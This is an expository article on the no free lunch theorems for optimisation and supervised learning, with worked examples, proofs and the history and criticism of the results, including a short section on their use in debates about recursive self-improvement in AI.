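# The no free lunch theorems and what they mean for neural networks and self-improving AI

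## Search, learning and averages over all problems

The no free lunch theorems are a family of mathematical results about search and machine learning, most of them from the 1990s. They compare methods by their uniform average, which is their performance averaged over every possible problem, with each problem given the same weight. Any two methods for learning from examples have the same uniform average, and so do any two methods for searching through candidate solutions. In the simplest learning problems, this average is also the same as for blind guessing. A method that beats guessing on some problems therefore does worse than guessing on others, and the losses cancel the gains.

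The success of neural networks, the learning systems behind most current AI, seems to conflict with this result. They recognise faces, translate between languages and write working computer programs, even on inputs that were not in their training data. Blind guessing achieves none of that. The mathematics is sound, so any explanation of how the networks learn has to be consistent with it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal every morning and, before tasting it, predicts whether it will be good or bad, using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. There are 128 possible prediction methods, because a method must fix one of two guesses for each of seven possible records (one empty record, two of a single day, four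 of two days). Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. If the eight histories are equally likely, each method is therefore wrong exactly half the time on average. Predicting the same as yesterday does no better than predicting the opposite, or than predicting "good" every day.

### Searching and learning

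An objective function assigns a value to every candidate solution, and a search tries to find a solution whose value is as high or as low as possible. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A candidate solution is an order in which to visit the cities, and the objective function gives the length of that trip. With only ten cities, there are 181,440 different round trips.

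Black-box search gets information about an objective function only by evaluating it at chosen points. For the salesman, this means proposing a trip, receiving its length, and using the lengths so far to choose the next trip. One such method, hill descending, checks all the trips that differ from the current one by a small change, moves to the shortest of them and repeats. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, count most popular general-purpose methods as black-box, including evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection. They exclude branch and bound, which discards whole groups of trips by calculating the lengths of partial ones, because it relies on knowing how the objective function is put together.

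A black-box analysis can apply even when the objective function is known. A travelling salesman with a map knows the function completely, in the sense that he could compute the length of any trip. But Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that someone who runs the same program on every travelling salesman problem behaves exactly like someone who knows only that the problem is of that type.

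A learner is a procedure that takes labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling new inputs. In a second oatmeal story from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the eater can check before tasting whether a bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose the eater has already tasted six kinds. Those six, with their labels "good" or "bad", are the training data, and the learner has to return a rule that covers all eight. Generalisation is performance on inputs that were not in the training data, here the two untasted kinds. Off-training-set error is the error rate on those inputs alone. It leaves out the six tasted kinds because a stored list of their labels would be enough to get them right.

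Now suppose that all six tasted bowls were bad. Each of the two remaining kinds could still be good or bad, so four different rules fit this record, and the record alone gives no reason to prefer one. A learner that returns "every bowl is bad" has picked one anyway. Whatever makes a learner prefer one rule to another when both fit the data is its inductive bias. The notion goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Gordon and desJardins quote his 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. The word doesn't imply prejudice or error. A programmer may state the bias openly, for example by instructing the learner to return the shortest rule that fits, or the bias may follow from details of the procedure that nobody chose for that purpose.

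Whether a bias helps depends on which problems occur, and a probability distribution over problems describes how likely each one is. The count of oatmeal histories above used the uniform distribution, which gives each history a probability of 1/8. Suppose instead that the cook buys one bag of oats for all three mornings, so the bowls are either all good or all bad, each with probability 1/2. A method that guesses "good" on the first morning and then repeats yesterday's result is now wrong one time in six on average. A method that starts with the same guess but then predicts the opposite of yesterday's result is wrong five times in six. Only the probabilities of the histories have changed. With a single bag of oats, yesterday's bowl carries information about today's, and a distribution in which known values carry information about unseen ones is called a structured distribution. An algorithm's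 match with a distribution is how well it does on the problems that the distribution makes likely.

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed operation to the sum (such as replacing negative sums with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. Training usually begins with random weights. A program feeds in examples, measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, and calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Training is therefore a search in which the candidate solutions are settings of the weights and the objective function is the error on the training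 data. The search is not strictly black-box, because the program uses the slope of the objective function as well as its value. The network and its training procedure together make up a learner. A large network can fit the same training data with a vast number of weight settings, many of which would be useless on new inputs, yet training tends to arrive at settings that generalise.

### From Hume to the theorems

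The worry behind the theorems is much older than computers. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that however often two things have occurred together, "we have no reason to draw any inference" about cases beyond our experience. *No Free Lunch Theorems*, a reference site that Martin Sewell maintains, opens its account of the subject with that sentence. Hume reasoned that every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the two will be alike. Logic cannot establish this assumption, because nature could change tomorrow without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because past regularities are evidence about the future only if we already assume that they will continue, which makes the argument circular. Philosophers call this the problem of induction. Hume did not think that people should or could give up such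 inferences, and he attributed them to habit.

In 1954 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added a difficulty more relevant to machine learning. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald summarise it, even someone who knew that past patterns would continue would not know how to predict, because any record contains many patterns that lead to different predictions. For example, the record of six bad bowls fits the pattern "all bowls are bad", but if the eater has never tried a hot, bright, smelly bowl, it also fits "all bowls are bad except the hot, bright, smelly ones".

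Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the trouble with uniform weights back at least to the logician George Boole, who observed in 1854 that if every ball in a bag is as likely to be black as white, the balls already drawn don't help predict later ones. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same problem in 1950, while looking for a logical rule for how evidence should change beliefs. He saw that giving equal weight to every complete history of the world, though it sounds neutral, amounts to never letting past experience influence expectations.

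Mitchell brought the matter into machine learning in 1980 by arguing that learning without bias is futile. A learner that judges rules only by strict consistency with its examples keeps every rule that fits them. If all labellings are allowed, half of the remaining rules classify any given new input as good and half as bad, so the learner has no basis for classifying inputs it has not seen.

More than a decade passed before anyone turned this into a general theorem comparing learners. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, published an early version in 1992. The best-known early form is in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994), which states that good performance in some learning situations comes with an equal amount of bad performance in others. According to Wolpert, Schaffer built on a preprint of what became *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between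 Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996). That paper compares any two learners A and B by their error on inputs outside the training set and concludes that, loosely speaking, "as many" problems favour A as favour B. Wolpert credits the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler.

Wolpert and William Macready proved the counterpart for search, circulating a report in 1995 and publishing the journal paper in 1997. They illustrate it with hill climbing, which always moves to the best neighbouring point. If the goal is to find the highest value of an objective function, then averaged over all possible objective functions, hill climbing does no better than picking points at random, or even than hill descending, which always moves the wrong way.

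Readers have disagreed ever since about how much this matters. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite computer scientists who rank the theorems for learning among the most important in their field, and the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who reads them as a radical form of Hume's scepticism. The theorem for search implies that an algorithm that beats its rivals on a set of tests must do worse than them on average over the problems outside the tests, and equally well over all problems together. Strauss and Balasubramanian overstate this in *No Free Lunch*, an introduction to the 1997 paper, when they write that anyone who demonstrates a better search algorithm on a set of tests has thereby proved it worse.

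Rao and colleagues soon objected. In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995), they accepted Schaffer's law as true but replied that his sum ignores how probable each problem is, and so is relevant only in "a uniformly random universe". Wolpert does not claim that all problems are equally probable. He wrote in 1996 that he was making no claim about how algorithms compare in practice, and he describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions. The remaining disagreement is over who must justify their assumptions. Wolpert argued in 1996 that users of a learner have no formal justification for it until they can show that it suits the problems they face. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert first had to justify putting equal weight on every problem, and that he never did.

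### Recursive self-improvement

The theorems also come up in a debate about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the methods that produce AI systems, including its own successors. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this process in the 1960s. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

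Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes recursive self-improvement from ordinary improvement by requiring that the system "gets better at getting better". A program that buys itself more memory does not qualify, because it runs faster but is no better at improving itself. A program that engineers a faster kind of memory might qualify. Yampolskiy also requires that the gains continue and grow over time. The broader definition above does not, so a system could meet it by improving its successors for a few generations and then stalling.

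In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement. Engineers have since put parts of the process into practice. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external measure of quality. They use "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for a process that would also change the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. They mention a report from the AI company Anthropic that its model, Claude, was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing which research problems to pursue remained a bottleneck.

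Some critics of Good's argument cite the theorems. They argue that if no method is better than another when averaged over all problems, there seems to be no general ability that a machine could increase, and every gain on some problems should be offset by losses on others. Some of their opponents reply that real problems are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible problems, and conclude that the theorems put no limit on how far improvement can go.

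## The theorem for optimisation

Both sides of that dispute rely on Theorem 1 of Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper, a result about search. The theorem is about the sequences of values that algorithms obtain, and the proof is a short counting argument. People usually quote the theorem as "all algorithms are equal", which leaves out most of its content.

### The statement

Let X be the set of candidate solutions and Y the set of values they can have, both finite, with sizes |X| and |Y|. An objective function f gives each point in X one value from Y. Each point can have any of |Y| values, so there are |Y|^|X| possible functions. With 100 points and ten possible values, there are 10¹⁰⁰ functions.

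A search algorithm, for the purposes of the theorem, is a rule that takes the points queried so far, together with their values, and picks a new point. After m queries it has obtained a sequence of values y₁, …, yₘ. Write P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, a) for the probability that algorithm a obtains exactly this sequence in its first m queries of the function f. Then for any two algorithms a and b, any number of queries m and any sequence of values,

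Σ_f P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, b)

where Σ_f means that we add up the probabilities for all |Y|^|X| functions.

An algorithm that makes no random choices either obtains the sequence on a given function or doesn't, so each probability is 0 or 1 and each sum is the number of functions on which the algorithm obtains the sequence. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (Alabert, Caballero and colleagues, 2014) also gives this version, in which algorithms a and b obtain any given sequence on the same number of functions.

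Over all functions, a therefore gets each possible score as often as b does, on any measure of success that depends only on the values obtained, such as the lowest value so far or the number of queries before the first value below some target. Their best scores, worst scores and spreads therefore agree, as well as their averages. Igel and Toussaint point out in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that for every function on which a does well there must be some function on which b does exactly as well.

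### The proof

Suppose an algorithm has queried a few points. The functions that agree with the values it obtained include every possible combination of values on the remaining points. At any unqueried point, exactly 1/|Y| of these functions take each possible value, whatever the earlier values were. Under the uniform average, the next value is therefore equally likely to be any of the |Y| possible values, whichever new point the algorithm queries.

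To turn this into a proof, take an algorithm a that makes no random choices and count the functions on which it obtains a particular sequence y₁, …, yₘ. Its first point, x₁, is the same for every function because it has seen no values yet, and the function must have the value y₁ there. Together, x₁ and y₁ determine the algorithm's next point, x₂, which is different from x₁, and the function must have the value y₂ there. Continuing in this way fixes the function's values at m different points and leaves the other |X| − m points free, so there are |Y|^(|X| − m) such functions. The algorithm affects which functions these are but not how many there are, which proves the theorem. Each sequence of m values therefore occurs for a fraction 1/|Y|^m of all functions.

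Wolpert and Macready reach the same number in their 1995 report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*. Their formal proof proceeds one query at a time, showing that each further query divides the count by |Y| whichever algorithm makes it.

The computer scientist Joseph Culberson avoids the counting in *On the Futility of Blind Search* by imagining an adversary inside the black box who has not yet decided what the objective function is. Whenever the algorithm queries a new point, the adversary picks a value from Y at random, reports it and writes it down. If the algorithm queries an old point again, the adversary repeats the old answer. The algorithm can't influence the random picks, so every algorithm faces the same odds. If the adversary continues until every point has a value, each of the |Y|^|X| functions is equally likely to result. Playing against this adversary is therefore the same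 as searching a function drawn from the uniform distribution.

The theorem also covers randomised algorithms. Such an algorithm could make all its coin flips before it starts, and each possible list of flips would then give an algorithm without random choices. By the count above, these algorithms all have the same average performance over all functions, so the randomised algorithm has that average too. This includes random search, which picks unqueried points at random, so every algorithm has the same average performance as random search over all functions.

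### Three inputs

The smallest interesting case has three points, A, B and C, and two possible values, 0 and 1, which gives eight functions. Suppose the goal is to find a 1 within two queries. One algorithm always queries A and then B. Another queries A first, then B if the value at A was 1 or C if it was 0.

| Values at A, B, C | Fixed order obtains | Adaptive order obtains |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
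| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In each column, every one of the four possible sequences appears exactly twice, matching the formula's value of 2^(3 − 2) = 2. Both algorithms find a 1 in six of the eight functions, but not the same six. Only the adaptive order succeeds when C alone has a 1, and only the fixed order succeeds when B alone does.

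No other rule for the second query would do better. If the first value is 1, the search has already succeeded. If it is 0, four functions remain, and each unqueried point has the value 1 in two of them. The chance of success is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 for any algorithm that queries two different points.

### Hill climbing and hill descending

The same reasoning explains the tie between hill climbing and hill descending. For example, a search for high values might cover 100 points in a row, each with a value from 0 to 9. Both algorithms start at point 50, where the value is 5, and check the two neighbours. Point 49 has a value of 2 and point 51 has a value of 8. Hill climbing moves to 51 and queries 52 next, while hill descending moves to 49 and queries 48.

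So far the two algorithms are level, because Wolpert and Macready count every value an algorithm has obtained, including those of neighbours it checked but didn't move to. Hill descending therefore gets credit for the 8 as well. Only their next values can separate them. Among all the functions with a 2, a 5 and an 8 at those three points, each value from 0 to 9 is equally common at point 52, and the same is true at point 48, so the climber's next value is no more likely to be high than the descender's.

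One function has the value 9 at point 52 and 3 at point 48, so climbing works. A second function is identical except that those two values are swapped, so descending works instead. The second function looks strange, since its 8 is next to a 3 and its 2 is next to a 9, but the uniform average gives both functions the same weight.

People who expect hill climbing to win usually picture smooth functions, in which the neighbours of a high point are also fairly high. Such functions are very rare among those being averaged. Of the 10¹⁰⁰ functions on 100 points, at most 10 × 3⁹⁹, or fewer than one in 10⁵¹, never change by more than 1 from one point to the next. Anyone who expects smoothness is assuming a non-uniform distribution of problems, under which the two algorithms can differ.

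### Ties on average and results on single problems

Two algorithms that tie on average over all functions can still perform very differently on some of them. Suppose a million points in a row have a single peak, with values that rise up to it and fall after it. An algorithm can query two neighbouring points in the middle, see which way the slope goes, discard the downhill half and repeat. It finds the peak in about 40 queries, while blind picking needs about 500,000 on average. Its losses on other functions offset this advantage in the average over all functions.

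An algorithm that only ties with blind picking can still give good results. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of queries needed to reach an optimum, over all functions with n optimal points, as (|X| + 1)/(n + 1). If the lengths of the 181,440 ten-city trips had nothing to do with the routes and one trip was the shortest, any algorithm would need 90,720.5 queries on average to find it. A good but imperfect solution takes far fewer. Wolpert and Macready calculate how fast the best value so far improves under the uniform average. By their formula, 300 queries are enough to find a value in the best 1% of the possible range on about 95% of functions. This holds for every algorithm and for any number of points above 300. Wolpert and Macready suggest using such figures as a benchmark, since there is little reason to think an algorithm suits a real problem if it improves no faster than this.

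Two algorithms with identical averages can also differ in the largest margin by which each can beat the other. Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head minimax distinction and construct an example with three points, A, B and C, and three possible values, 1, 2 and 3. Each algorithm makes two queries. Finding a 2 and a 3, in either order, gives a score of two, a 1 and a 2 give zero, and any other pair gives one. The first algorithm starts at A, then goes to B after a 1 or a 2 and to C after a 3. The second starts at B, then goes to A after a 1 and to C after a 2. The argument doesn't depend on where it goes after a 3, so let that be A.

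If the values at A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, the first algorithm obtains a 1 and a 2 and scores zero, while the second obtains a 2 and a 3 and scores two. Across all 27 functions, the second algorithm wins by two points on this one and by one point on three others. The first wins by one point on five, and they tie on the other 18. Each gains five points from its wins, so their averages are equal, as the theorem requires. But the second algorithm never loses by more than one point, while the first can lose by two.

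The same example shows that one popular version of the theorem is not literally true. In their 1995 abstract, Wolpert and Macready wrote that if one algorithm beats another on some functions, then "loosely speaking" there must be exactly as many on which it loses. In this example, one algorithm wins on five functions and the other on four. Wolpert's 2020 chapter corrects the claim by weighting each win and loss by its size.

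It is hard to tell how much head-to-head distinctions matter. The scoring rule in the example is contrived, since it gives a pair of 3s fewer points than a 2 and a 3. Wolpert and Macready proved that the two algorithms must query some of the same points for such a distinction to arise, but they didn't know how often it does. In 2020 Wolpert still listed the subject as future research and speculated that it might one day justify some rules of thumb that nearly everybody uses.

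### The assumptions

The theorem needs X and Y to be finite. Any search on a digital computer satisfies this, because the machine stores each number in a fixed number of bits, typically 32 or 64. The restriction matters more in theory. Alabert and colleagues studied random functions on the real numbers from 0 to 1 and found that all algorithms still tie if each input gets its own independent random value from the same distribution. Such functions are too irregular to be useful models, however. If the random values follow a bell curve, almost every function is unbounded in both directions and has no minimum to search for. When Alabert and colleagues also required a standard technical condition (measurability) and finite variances, all algorithms tied only on random functions that were essentially constant.

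The theorem also assumes that no algorithm queries the same point twice. Many real ones do, including the standard forms of evolutionary algorithms, and this wastes queries. In the three-input example, an algorithm that queries A twice finds a 1 in only four of the eight functions. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct queries, as if the algorithm had skipped its repeats, and they argue that distinct queries are usually what takes money or time. This is a reasonable way to isolate the question they care about, but it means the theorem ignores a real difference in quality between algorithms that repeat queries and those that don't. Igel and Toussaint mention the practical remedy, which is to give the algorithm a database of the points it has already queried. When queries are slow or expensive and memory is plentiful, this improves the algorithm even under the uniform average.

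Performance must also depend only on the values that an algorithm obtains. That rules out scores that directly compare two algorithms' results, which researchers often use for problems with several goals, such as making a part both light and cheap. In two 2003 papers, whose abstracts are collected on Sewell's site, *No Free Lunch Theorems*, David Corne and Joshua Knowles showed that under one such score, every algorithm beats some rival in total, even over a set of problems on which the usual ties hold. They also showed that algorithms for problems with several goals can differ in average performance if they use different rules for which solutions to keep.

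In Theorem 1 the objective function stays the same throughout the search. Wolpert and Macready prove a similar tie for functions that change between queries, by averaging over all the ways the function could change, provided that two different functions never turn into the same one. If the searcher knows how the function changes, the tie can disappear. Suppose the values sit in a row and all shift one place to the right after every query. An algorithm that also moves one place to the right each time gets the same value every time. Wolpert and Macready describe a better algorithm for finding low values, which keeps moving with the first value if it is low and queries somewhere else if it is high. This algorithm can be expected to do better even on average over all functions.

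The restriction to black-box search probably excludes the most. Someone who can read the formula f(x) = (x − 3)² knows without a single query that the minimum is at x = 3. There are less extreme cases too. John Woodward and James Neil pointed out in 2003, in another abstract on Sewell's site, that a search can sometimes reject a candidate without evaluating it completely. For example, a salesman adding up the legs of a trip can stop as soon as the running total exceeds the best complete trip so far. The theorem counts only whole queries, so it doesn't account for the work this saves. Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener had already argued in 1998 that the theorem's whole scenario is a poor model of real-life optimisation.

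The theorem also takes no account of computing time. An algorithm that needs a year to choose each point gets the same score as one that needs a millisecond, provided that they obtain the same values. Complexity theory, which does study computing time, deals with a different kind of limit on algorithms. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved it, that no algorithm can solve every travelling salesman problem, that is, find the shortest round trip through any given set of cities, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of cities. This limit would apply even to algorithms that have the whole map, and it concerns travelling salesman problems alone, with no averaging over arbitrary functions. Culberson considers conjectures of this kind a much heavier restriction on what search algorithms can achieve than the no free lunch theorems.

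## The theorems for learning from examples

A search algorithm chooses which points to evaluate, but a learner usually has to work with whatever examples it receives. Two theorems about learners share the name "no free lunch". Wolpert's, from 1996, is about a learner's average performance over all possible ways of labelling the inputs. The other, from a standard 2014 textbook by the computer scientists Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, is about the worst case for each learner.

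People often confuse these theorems. A 2019 blog post, *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem*, complains that many people cite Wolpert's paper for the claim that no one model can be best at everything, without having read it. That claim is closer to the textbook theorem than to Wolpert's. Specialists make mistakes too. In *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf partly credit the proof of the averaged theorem for learning to Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper, which is about search.

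### The average over all target functions

Let X be a finite set of inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1. The target function f is the true labelling. In its simplest form, Wolpert's theorem is that

(1/2^|X|) Σ_f E[off-training-set error of A on f] = 1/2

for every learner A, where Σ_f adds up all 2^|X| target functions and E is the expected value over training sets. The result holds for any distribution over the inputs, as long as some inputs remain unseen.

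Suppose each input is three binary digits, so there are eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111. The training set contains five of them. 000, 001, 010 and 011 have the label 0, and 100 has the label 1. One learner returns the rule that the label equals the first digit, so it predicts 1 for the three unseen inputs. Another always predicts the most common label in its data, which is 0. The three unseen inputs can be labelled in eight ways.

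| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | First-digit learner gets right | Majority learner gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |

Both columns add up to 12, so each learner gets 1.5 of the three unseen inputs right on average. Any other predictions would give the same total, because each of these inputs is labeled 1 in four of the completions and 0 in the other four.

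There are 32 possible sets of labels for the five training examples. Each set leaves eight possible completions, which accounts for all 256 target functions, and the average is 1.5 within every group of eight. Under the uniform average, therefore, no learner has an advantage even after seeing the training data, however regular the data look.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also state the theorem for noisy labels, where the same kind of bowl is good on some days and bad on others. Each input then has its own probability of being good. If all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally likely, independently for each input, the expected error on unseen inputs is again 1/2.

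The tie depends on how we score mistakes. Suppose the learner may predict any number from 0 to 1, and the penalty is the squared difference between prediction and label. Always predicting 1/2 gives a penalty of 1/4 on each unseen input, while predicting 0 or 1 gives an average penalty of 1/2, so predicting 1/2 is better even under the uniform average. Wolpert's companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), is about differences between learners that do exist.

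### The worst case for each learner

In the textbook theorem, for any learner and any number of examples m up to half the number of inputs, there is a probability distribution over labelled examples on which some rule has zero error, but the learner, after seeing m random examples, has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The theorem's statement involves no average. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the error in this theorem counts all inputs, including those in the training set. The paper also proves a version based on the length of computer programs.

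The proof uses only 2m of the possible inputs, which can be labelled in 2^(2m) ways. Each labelling defines a distribution that draws one of the 2m inputs at random and attaches its label. After m draws, at least m inputs remain unseen. For any unseen input, the labellings can be sorted into pairs that differ only on that input. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training set, so the learner returns the same rule for both, and its prediction for the unseen input is right for one and wrong for the other. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is therefore wrong half the time on each unseen input. At least half of the 2m inputs are unseen, so its average error is at least 1/4. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average, so there is a distribution on which the learner's expected error is at least 1/4.

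The figures of 1/8 and 1/7 come from one more step. Let p be the probability that the error is 1/8 or more. The error is at most 1 in those cases and less than 1/8 in all others, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the expected error is at least 1/4, p is at least 1/7.

The proof uses the uniform average only to show that a bad labelling exists. The main criticism of Wolpert's theorem, that real problems are not uniformly distributed, therefore doesn't affect the textbook theorem.

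For every learner there is a distribution on which it fails. This does not imply that there is a distribution on which every learner fails, and with noise-free labels there is none, because for any labelling, one possible learner ignores its data and always returns that labelling. For example, suppose there are eight kinds of bowl, and an eater remembers four tastings and assumes that every other kind is bad. If all eight kinds are good, this eater is wrong about at least half of them. An eater who assumes that untasted kinds are good makes no mistakes in that case, but is wrong about at least half if all eight are bad.

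Wolpert's theorem has a similar consequence, because a learner whose average error is 1/2 must have an error of at least 1/2 on some target function, and the learner that always returns that function has no error on it. The people the blog post criticises are therefore citing a real consequence of Wolpert's paper, although it isn't the main result.

### Guarantees fixed in advance

Learning theorists want to know in advance how many examples a learner needs. They call a class of rules PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some learner can meet any required accuracy and confidence with a number of examples that is fixed in advance and is enough for every distribution. For example, the requirement might be a 90% chance that the learner's error is within 0.1 of the error of the best rule in the class.

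Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, recalls the textbook's corollary that the class of all functions on an infinite set of inputs is not PAC learnable. No number of examples m is enough for the 90% guarantee. An infinite set contains 2m inputs however large m is, so by the textbook theorem there is a distribution on which some function has zero error but the learner's error is at least 0.125 with a probability of more than 0.14.

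If there are finitely many possible inputs, a learner could eventually see almost all of them, but this is rarely practical. Forty yes-or-no features give 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. The theorem rules out the 90% guarantee for any learner that sees up to about 550 billion examples.

None of this makes any particular problem unlearnable. The bad distribution depends on the learner and on the number of examples, and a learner that stores its examples will master it after seeing all 2m inputs. This learner also approaches zero error on any noise-free problem whose inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there is no limit, known in advance, on how long that takes. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf conclude that the averaged theorem makes learning impossible if every distribution counts, and that the only chance for learning is to exclude the artificial ones. Goldblum and colleagues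 warn against confusing a problem on which a learner generalises badly with an unusual or hostile test input that fools a network after successful training.

### Which inputs to count

In the three-digit example, a learner that only stores its five training labels has an average error of 3/16 over all eight inputs but 1/2 over the three unseen ones. Wolpert counts only errors on unseen inputs, and compares this to ignoring repeated queries in search. Most learning theorists instead measure the chance of a mistake on a fresh example from the same source, whether or not its input appeared in training.

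Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think Wolpert's measure is clearly better when labels are noisy. A hot, bright, smelly bowl might be good seven times out of ten, so a single tasting doesn't settle what to predict next time, and the learner can still learn more about inputs it has already seen.

The choice between the two measures usually makes little numerical difference. If an input has k yes-or-no features and all 2^k inputs are equally likely, the probability that a fresh input repeats one of n training inputs is at most n/2^k, and the two expected errors differ by no more than this. With 40 features and a million examples, the difference is less than one in a million. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take this bound from a 2006 paper by Roos and colleagues, who found that the two measures are often close even when some inputs are more likely than others.

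Wolpert denies that results about error on all inputs automatically carry over to error on unseen inputs, or the reverse, however many inputs there are. He is right about small differences. Suppose two learners make the same predictions for unseen inputs, but one repeats its training labels and the other reverses them. The first has lower error over all inputs on every noise-free target function, even though the two always tie on unseen inputs. But with n training examples and 2^k equally likely inputs, this advantage is at most n/2^k, so it can't explain a large difference between two learners when k is 40 and n is a million.

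His other complaint is harder to answer. The usual guarantees hold the target function fixed and average over the training sets that might have occurred, but a user has one training set and doesn't know the function. Sterkenburg, who defends the guarantees, accepts part of this. Even if a rule's training error was likely, before sampling, to be close to its true error, it doesn't follow without further argument that a rule with a low training error on the actual sample probably has a low true error.

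### Guarantees relative to a model

Learning theory includes many proofs that some methods work better than others, which seems to contradict Wolpert's tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve this by asking what counts as a learner. Both no free lunch theorems treat a learner as a function of the data alone. Many standard methods also need a model, which here means a set of candidate rules. The user might supply all decision trees of a certain size, or all neural networks with a certain structure. Empirical risk minimisation, probably the most common method, returns the rule in the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data.

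If the model contains N rules and the n examples are independent draws from one source, the expected error of the rule this method returns exceeds the error of the best rule in the model by at most √(ln N / 2n). With a million rules and 10,000 examples, this margin is about 0.026. With a trillion rules, it is only about 0.037. The guarantee requires no assumption about which target functions are likely.

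But the best rule in the model may be poor. Suppose the model for the three-digit inputs contains eight rules: always 0, always 1, and the six rules that copy or reverse one of the digits. If the true label is a copy of the third digit, the model contains a perfect rule. If the true label is 1 whenever the number of 1s is odd, each of the eight rules is wrong on exactly four of the eight inputs. Any method that has to choose among these rules then fails, including empirical risk minimisation, though a learner with a different model could succeed.

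Once a user has chosen a model, empirical risk minimisation becomes a function of the data alone, and both no free lunch theorems apply to it. Sterkenburg's earlier paper, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), describes the general method as having a "model-relative" justification, meaning that it works well relative to whichever suitable model the user supplies. No model has an absolute justification, which would require it to work well in every situation.

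The uniform average still poses a puzzle. By the same mathematics, a method that returns the rule with the most training mistakes comes as close to the worst rule in the model as empirical risk minimisation comes to the best. Yet by Wolpert's theorem, both methods have an average off-training-set error of 1/2, and with 40 features, including the training inputs barely changes that average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that both results can hold because, under the uniform average, the best and worst rules in a model of moderate size perform about equally badly. A rule chosen in advance agrees with a random labelling of a trillion inputs almost exactly half the time, so both methods are choosing among rules that all perform like coin flips. The perverse method does worse when the model contains some rules that are clearly better than others.

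This leaves the user to justify the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of confusing two claims. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. On this view, someone who trains a learner to recognise fish has to defend a set of rules for recognising fish, not a theory of how orderly the universe is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this defence will rely on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own, so Hume's problem remains.

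Their distinction is also less clear for neural networks. A large network can represent almost any continuous function, so the set of available rules is too broad to express its inductive bias. Much of that bias comes from the training procedure.

### Trading fit for simplicity

Sterkenburg's 2026 paper extends the model-relative argument to regularisation, which means accepting a worse fit to the training data in exchange for a simpler rule. He measures the simplicity of a whole class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can divide three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The class of all functions on an infinite set is therefore not PAC learnable, because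 it can label any number of inputs in every way.

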